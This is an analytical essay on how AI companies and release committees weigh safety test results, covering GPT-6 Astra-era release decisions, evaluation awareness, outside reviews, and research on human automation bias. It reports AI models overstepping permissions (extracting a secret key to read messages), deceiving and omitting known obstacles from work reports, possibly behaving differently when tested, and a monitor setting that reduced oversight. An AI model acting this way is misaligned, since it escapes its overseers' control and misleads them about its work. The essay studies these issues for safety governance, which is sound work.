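The largest doubt about all of these tests is whether Astra behaves the same way when it thinks it is being tested. Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping. Astra may also behave well because it suspects a test.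 Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning level and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI's simulation of coding work came closer to normal use. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to AI models, and another model checked what Astra and Sol did with them. The checker flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference too large to be chance. When asked to look into duplicate notifications in one task, Astra extracted a secret key and used it to read messages without asking for permission. Astra's rate was 0.063%, or about one task in 1,600, so a million similar tasks would produce around 630 such actions. If customers gave Astra twice as much work as they had given Sol, the total would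 be about the same despite the halved rate, and a more capable model might do more damage each time.

Most of the evidence supports the claim that Astra behaved better than Sol. A release decision also depends on whether Astra behaved well enough, which a comparison with an older model cannot show. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, but wrote that the alignment results made it confident in releasing Astra anyway. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the tests' limits and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. That caution would have been more useful to readers on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that the tests had found no attacks and called Astra its most aligned model yet.

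### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this later that day. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

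Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That made its faults more serious, because people who leave a model to work alone have fewer chances to notice when it oversteps or misreports what it did.

OpenAI's public explanation leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but the bar could be a number fixed before the tests or a judgement made after reading the results. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify which. It allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe partly because it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception, but doesn't define "sufficiently minimal". It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra had to meet the same bar a few weeks earlier, or whether the Safety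 Advisory Group had recommended withholding its successor.

Even with the same values and the same bar for risk, it would have been easier to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra than GPT-6 Astra. The cost of a needless delay, D, was smaller because customers already had a very similar model. Take the earlier illustration in which a severe harm (L) costs 200 billion dollars. If delaying GPT-6 Astra would have cost 2 billion dollars and delaying the upgrade only 0.2 billion, the cut-offs from D/(D + L) are:

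| Decision | D | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-6 Astra | 2 billion | 0.99% |
| Replace it with GPT-6.1 Astra | 0.2 billion | 0.10% |

A company could accept a 0.5% risk to release the original model and refuse an extra 0.5% for the upgrade without contradicting itself. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI would give up an upgrade because of poor test results, but it is weaker evidence that the company would give up a whole new generation of models.

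Although OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it published safety results for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### GPT-6.2 Astra

Seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The case for release did not rest on a clear improvement over GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. According to the company's findings, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also worse at resisting attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk ones. It showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

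Leaving out known obstacles is a kind of deception, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section called "Blocker Deception". So OpenAI released a model that was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect, shortly after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra for high levels of deception. The withheld model may have been much worse, in which case both decisions were reasonable. But the comparisons Mowshowitz describes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much the released model improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

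GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model meets this threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The framework requires strong security for such a model, and OpenAI increased its monitoring as well. Mowshowitz credits the company for acknowledging the rating but doubts that the precautions would be enough in the cases that matter most.

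He also argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a newer model can do more harm and is better at recognising tests. The argument about harm is persuasive, because the same rate of misbehaviour carries more risk in a model that can do more damage. The argument about tests is less certain, because mentioning a test more often does not prove that a model behaves differently during it. But OpenAI would have to show that the model's behaviour does not change before treating an unchanged score as equally reassuring.

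### Were the scores doing their job?

There is a good case that OpenAI treated its tests as more than a formality. Through them, it found Astra's worrying hacking ability before the public had access to the model. It did not simply accept or dismiss the perfect benchmark score, and it delayed some of its work at considerable expense. It then abandoned a product that was due within weeks because of test results.

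Outside experts welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but disagreed about how much it proved. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair up to a point, but carmakers have to meet public standards for brakes. Baronchelli also pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

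Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that a company would stop a release, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions rather than a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead on regulation. Both objected to having to trust a company to assess its own work, though neither would necessarily have made a different decision about this model.

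Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Repeated testing can make matters worse. Suppose a test catches 90% of models with a dangerous tendency, and a company keeps producing new versions that all still have it. If the test results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A committee that saw only the version that passed would think there had been a 10% chance of missing the problem. In practice the results would not be independent, and developers usually change something they hope will help. The committee should still want to know how many versions failed first and what changed.

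OpenAI partly addressed this for GPT-6 Astra. It built the tests in the first two rows of the behaviour table after it had finished training the model, and it did not create training tasks to imitate the planted-target test. But by the time OpenAI ran the same three kinds of test on GPT-6.1 Terra, its developers knew what the tests looked for. The company can keep writing new tests, as it did after the perfect ExploitBench score, but that makes it harder to compare models over time.

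Baronchelli's research found that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict, and many agents had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI tested whether Astra would contact other agents or follow their instructions, and Astra did this far less than Sol. But OpenAI acknowledged that none of these measurements covered communication between agents working for the same user, which it had seen in internal testing.

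The evidence supports OpenAI's use of its hacking tests more strongly than its use of alignment tests. Experts could confirm an alarming hacking result by watching the model break into a system. There is no comparable way to check a reassuring alignment result before release, and the best outside test found behaviour that OpenAI's closest equivalent missed.

### Three dismissals

The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider evidence beyond the scores, including doubts that employees are willing to express. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information.

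The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's reports, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The news site Forkast reported that Korbak had also publicly expressed concern about how hard Astra was to monitor, but that does not show the reason for the dismissals.

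The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts, and each could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a sound safety concern. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting details of a model that can attack computer systems, but outside evaluators need such details to do their work.

The effect on other employees matters whichever account is right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, the group would hear fewer objections to a release without the model being any safer. Its members could then make an error of omission like that of Skitka's students, who assumed nothing was wrong when the computer gave no alert. OpenAI's framework lets employees report possible violations and request summaries of test results, but those rights help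 only if people feel safe using them.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

In late November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

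Two dozen people are too few to show what most staff believe at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter about safety. Because the sources are unnamed, readers also cannot question them about what they saw. But Anthropic's own staff survey had problems too, and employees may be less frank with their employer than with a journalist. The report is better evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies than of how common those doubts are. It concerns unreleased models, so it does not show that releasing GPT-6 Astra was a mistake.

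OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about internal models, because the models responsible were in testing at the time.

This changes the calculation for a release committee. The earlier formula assumed that a model does no harm if the company holds it back. Let r be the probability of a severe harm if the company keeps using the model internally, and let D be the cost of not releasing it. Releasing then has an expected cost of pL, and internal use costs rL + D. Keeping the model internal is cheaper only if

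p − r > D/L.

Suppose L is 200 billion dollars, D is 2 billion, p is 3% and r is 2.5%. Release has an expected cost of 6 billion dollars and internal use costs 7 billion, so release looks better. But if the company could stop using the model altogether at a cost of 4 billion, that would be better than either, and a committee that compares only release with internal use would never consider it. Some of the employees Mills describes were debating whether to keep future models internal, and others whether to train them at all.

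## Procedures meant to correct over-reliance, and whether release committees use them

Researchers have tested several ways to stop people from following incorrect scores. Many of these remedies also make people reject correct ones, so a fair test has to count both mistakes. AI companies' published policies include few of these remedies and rely more on thresholds, senior executives and, increasingly, outside reviewers.

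### Answering before seeing the score

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers, and a quarter of them were wrong. In some rounds, participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes the AI's confidence. In others, they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

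When participants had to think first, they followed 48% of the wrong suggestions instead of 64%. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues give the top and bottom rows, which together imply the middle one. Thinking first gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the remedy improves accuracy only when

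19w > 5(1 − w), or w > 5/24 ≈ 21%.

With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the same remedy would probably make people slightly less accurate. It could still be worth using if following a wrong suggestion did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants found these set-ups more complex. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more than others on the full task, which included choosing the substitute, but both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient.

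The three ways of making people think did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that writing down an answer works better than a short delay. Writing down an answer does give a release committee the first estimate it needs to calculate the weight of advice, but the score may then have little influence. The child-protection teams in Douglas County formed an opinion before looking at the score, and the score then almost never changed their decision.

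### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation could help people find a flaw in the advice or just make the advice more convincing. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence as well as an explanation made no significant difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested progressively richer ways of presenting an AI's advice. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. As the presentation became richer, each percentage-point increase in the share of correct advice they accepted came with a 0.88-point increase in the share of wrong advice they accepted. If they had become more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct, the second increase would have been 1 point.

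The richer displays could still have improved decisions. The paper's figures imply that the advice was right 75% of the time, so each extra point of correct advice accepted changed overall accuracy by

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.53 points.

The gain would shrink to 0.06 points if the advice were right only half the time. So a committee that doesn't know how accurate its tests are can't tell whether presenting the results more persuasively will help it.

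*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled people whether the AI gave bare labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online workers 76%. When it added only written reasoning to the label, the two groups did not differ significantly. Fluent reasoning may have removed the tutors' advantage, though the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for that.

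Displays seem to work better when they include new evidence about which advice is wrong, as the coloured lights did for doctors using ChatGPT. A margin of error on a hacking test would show a committee how much the score might change with a different sample of problems, but it would not cover the larger uncertainty about how well the problems resemble real attacks.

### Accountability and the freedom to adjust

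In a later flight-simulator experiment, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Outside the laboratory, the effect probably depends on what people are blamed for. Kentucky judges seem to have become more lenient partly because a recommendation gave them a defence if releasing a defendant turned out badly. A manager whose superiors ask only whether the model passed its tests has a similar reason not to look beyond those tests.

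Letting people adjust an algorithm's output mainly corrects their tendency to discount it. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55 standard deviations. One such change, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, would also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm.

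Letting people intervene can also reassure them without improving decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which putting a human in the loop increased people's use of automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. The human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Tight limits on adjustment would prevent some bad changes but would also stop people from correcting large errors like those at the Allegheny hotline.

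### Two defensible scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether experts' decisions depended on an arbitrary choice of algorithm. They built two models to predict admission to a highly selective American university, one trained on a single year of past applicants and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants. In the 2022 cycle, the university's admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a 1-to-10 score from one of the two models, chosen at random. The officers did not know which model had produced the score.

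Where the models disagreed, their scores differed by about two points on average. The admission rate was about 4.4% when the higher score was shown and 4.0% when the lower score was shown. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.1).

This is good evidence that the officers did not follow the score mechanically. It is weaker evidence that the choice of model made no difference, because an increase of 1.1 points would mean admitting about a quarter more of these applicants. The officers may have given the score little weight, or used it but ignored small differences. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score as a rough guide with no cut-off.

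Comparing the two scores gives an estimate of how much each depends on the choice of model, which an officer who saw only one score could not make. If each model's own error has variance V and the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has variance 2V. From Lee and colleagues' figures, the variance of the difference is about 4.1, so V is about 2.1 and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from this source alone. Errors that both models share would add to this.

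A release committee that sees only one version of a test is in the same position as the officers, but it often has less other evidence and must apply a threshold. In the software speed-up test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's threshold with standard tools but above it with experimental ones. Anthropic published both results, but a committee that saw only the first would have judged the model to be comfortably below the threshold.

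Averaging the two results would be wrong here. The admissions models were equally defensible estimates of the same thing, whereas a test for a dangerous ability should measure the most a model can do. Better tools can reveal ability that weaker tools miss, so the committee should usually give the higher result more weight. It also needs to know how many other set-ups the testers tried, since the highest of fifty noisy results may be due to chance.

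### When several people decide

Discussion gives people a chance to catch each other's mistakes, but it can also spread one person's trust in a score to the rest of the group. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups in an experiment with 326 online workers. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida, saw a prediction from the commercial risk score COMPAS, and decided whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The groups talked in a chatroom until they agreed.

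Groups followed the score more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. They were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction. In the chat logs, some groups used the score as a tiebreaker when members disagreed, which may partly explain their greater reliance on it.

To see how much a tiebreaker can matter, take three people who each follow a right score 70% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, independently of one another:

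| | One person | Majority of three | Three people who let the score settle any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a right score | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| Follow a wrong score | 40% | 35% | 78% |

A group of three that decides by majority vote is better than one person at telling right scores from wrong ones. If the score decides whenever members disagree, the group rejects a wrong score only when all three reject it. A release committee that treats a passed test as the default when members disagree would have the same problem, and one well-informed member's objection would not change the decision.

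In Chiang and colleagues' exploratory analysis, groups whose members had more diverse ways of thinking relied less on the score but were not more accurate. The trial by Grimon and Mills in Larimer County is more encouraging, since children did better when teams of social workers could see a score. The tool also reduced disparities between groups of children more when teams were larger. But teams made all the decisions, so the trial could not show whether individuals would have done worse.

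Giving people a second opinion also has drawbacks. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people could see a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. When they always saw both, they followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When they could choose whether to ask another person, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones.

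Agreement from one adviser can make people ignore another. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems and generally used it well. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice from another 64.5% of the time. A committee that already believes a model is safe might likewise dismiss a worrying test result if another result supported that belief.

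A group can also appoint someone to argue against the emerging view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) gave this job to a language model in groups with senior and junior members. One junior participant said of working with the AI, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and some doubted that it was worth the effort. Making dissent more comfortable is useful, but these reports don't show that it improves decisions.

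### Fixed thresholds or discretion

A company can also limit its committee's freedom by deciding in advance which results will stop a release. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a strong case for this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about policies from early 2025 and before. They argue that competition gives AI companies a powerful reason to underestimate risk. They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including from dangers nobody has identified, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. NASA, they note, often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it halt.

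If a company fixes the threshold early, it chooses it before knowing which product it will delay, and outsiders can see if the company later moves it. Collman and colleagues do not think a threshold on a capability test is enough, because a test shows only the least a model can do, and someone may later get the same model to do more. Their proposal also needs a credible estimate of p, the probability of harm, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. They argue that a company should still publish its best guess and its uncertainty so that others can criticise both.

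The best argument for discretion is that nobody can write a rule for a danger they have not foreseen. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although no threshold required the restriction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so a threshold set today may measure the wrong thing by next year.

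Some field evidence also favours discretion. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers who could see the score did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every child above a certain score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge in Dane County with either the risk score or a large language model would have made decisions worse. But most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. None of these officials worked for an organisation that would lose money by being cautious.

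A committee can be given discretion to overrule a test in one direction only. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 are dangerous, and a test flags 8 of the dangerous models and 18 of the safe ones. If the committee may release flagged models, it releases 12 of the 18 safe ones but also 3 of the 8 dangerous ones. If it may hold back unflagged models, it catches one of the two dangerous ones but also stops two safe ones.

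| Procedure | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the threshold | 2 | 18 |
| Override in either direction | 4 | 8 |
| Override only to be more cautious | 1 | 20 |

Let L again be the harm from a dangerous release and D the harm from a needless delay. Full discretion beats the fixed threshold only if 2L is less than 10D, or L is less than five times D. One-way discretion beats the threshold whenever L is more than twice D. A committee with better judgement than this one would do better with full discretion, but the more L exceeds D, the fewer dangerous models it can let through before the threshold becomes the better choice. The Allegheny hotline had a mild version of one-way discretion, since staff needed approval only to dismiss a flagged family.

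This approach would be burdensome with a test that flags nearly every model, as saturated tests do. The company would then need a way to replace the test without dropping the threshold. For example, it could require an outside body to agree that the new test is at least as strict.

### What twelve companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 policies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could raise their scores considerably by using methods that are already known.

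These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring involved judgement, and Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, helped write the framework behind the criteria. Anthropic replaced its policy during the study, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining that change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

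The companies scored highest on defining how they make go/no-go decisions. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this criterion, and six, including Amazon, scored 75% for setting out who decides and on what basis. They scored much lower on having people whose job includes challenging management. OpenAI scored 50% for its Safety Advisory Group, although the company's leaders can decide without it. G42 and NVIDIA also scored 50%, Anthropic and Meta scored 25%, and the other seven, including Amazon, scored 10% or less.

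Amazon's policy shows why a clear decision rule may not be enough. The team that tests a model must report any result above a critical threshold to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice-president who runs the team that built the model. This makes an alarming result hard to hide. But the rule does not require a report when a dangerous model passes because the test was too weak, which is when a challenger would be most useful.

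The tested remedies hardly appear in these policies. OpenAI's published process gives its advisory group a report on the test results without first having members write down their own estimates. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Only Microsoft explicitly named senior executives as the owners of particular risks. The experiments used novices and short tasks, so a company could reasonably doubt that any one remedy would help its own committee. But recording estimates first would take so little effort that the company could easily test whether it helps.

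California and New York require large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but set no minimum standard for the plan (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. A company can therefore break the law by not pausing at a threshold where it promised to pause, but it runs little legal risk if it promised only to "consider" pausing.

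### An outside review of a safety case

Outside reviewers can challenge a company's safety case without depending on the people who made it for their jobs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

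Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause such harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation at a basic level. Its tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini could not cause such harm, so the reviewers examined each premise.

The reviewers cited two accidents to dispute the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved sabotage or concealment, but both show how much damage a single change can do when ordinary checks fail. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which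 is losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release. If nobody had, then in some of their criticism they were judging a research paper by the standard of a release document. They praised the company for publishing the argument and the tests, which made their review possible.

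To avoid groupthink, the reviewers recommend that each team member assess the evidence alone before the group discusses it. They also advise reviewers to assess some questions themselves before reading the developer's assessment. This is close to the remedy in the meal experiment, and a release committee could adopt it without involving outsiders.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or four person-months. If they had worked full-time and divided the work perfectly, they might have finished in about three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous. A three-week review could fit that schedule only if it started early, and it would leave the company little time to reply or run new tests.

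### Assessors inside the company

An outside assessor who already knows a company's systems can start work sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have, usually in the company's own offices. The assessors would be there continuously and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Serious problems that the company has not resolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

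Two short trials suggest what this could achieve and what could limit it. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found that changing a single software setting could mislabel the agents' activity and make the system much less likely to check it. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could hardly have discovered this. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Even on site, they could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable.

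Companies have reason to worry about their secrets, because an assessor may see or overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, company-owned computers and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. They note that ordinary employees, who know at least as much, can often move to a competitor without waiting.

Assessors' independence is harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors keep editorial control, with the company able to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. But they also mention, as a way to reassure companies, clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings are published. Such withdrawals would undermine the public record. If three of ten assessments found serious problems and companies withdrew from two of those three, only one of the eight published reports would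 show serious problems. In Stelling and colleagues' study, none of the 12 companies had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

Assessors who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating assessors would reduce this risk, but each new one would need time to learn the systems. Few organisations can do this work, and assessors assigned to one company are not available to test models elsewhere.

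Embedded assessment also takes up the company's time, because staff have to vet and supervise the assessors and answer their questions. Whether it delays a release depends partly on when it begins. Assessors who arrive a week before the launch can either delay it or approve a model they barely understand, while those who have followed the model through training may need only a few days to check what has changed.

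The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, assessors could publish their concerns and take them to the board, but could not stop a release themselves.
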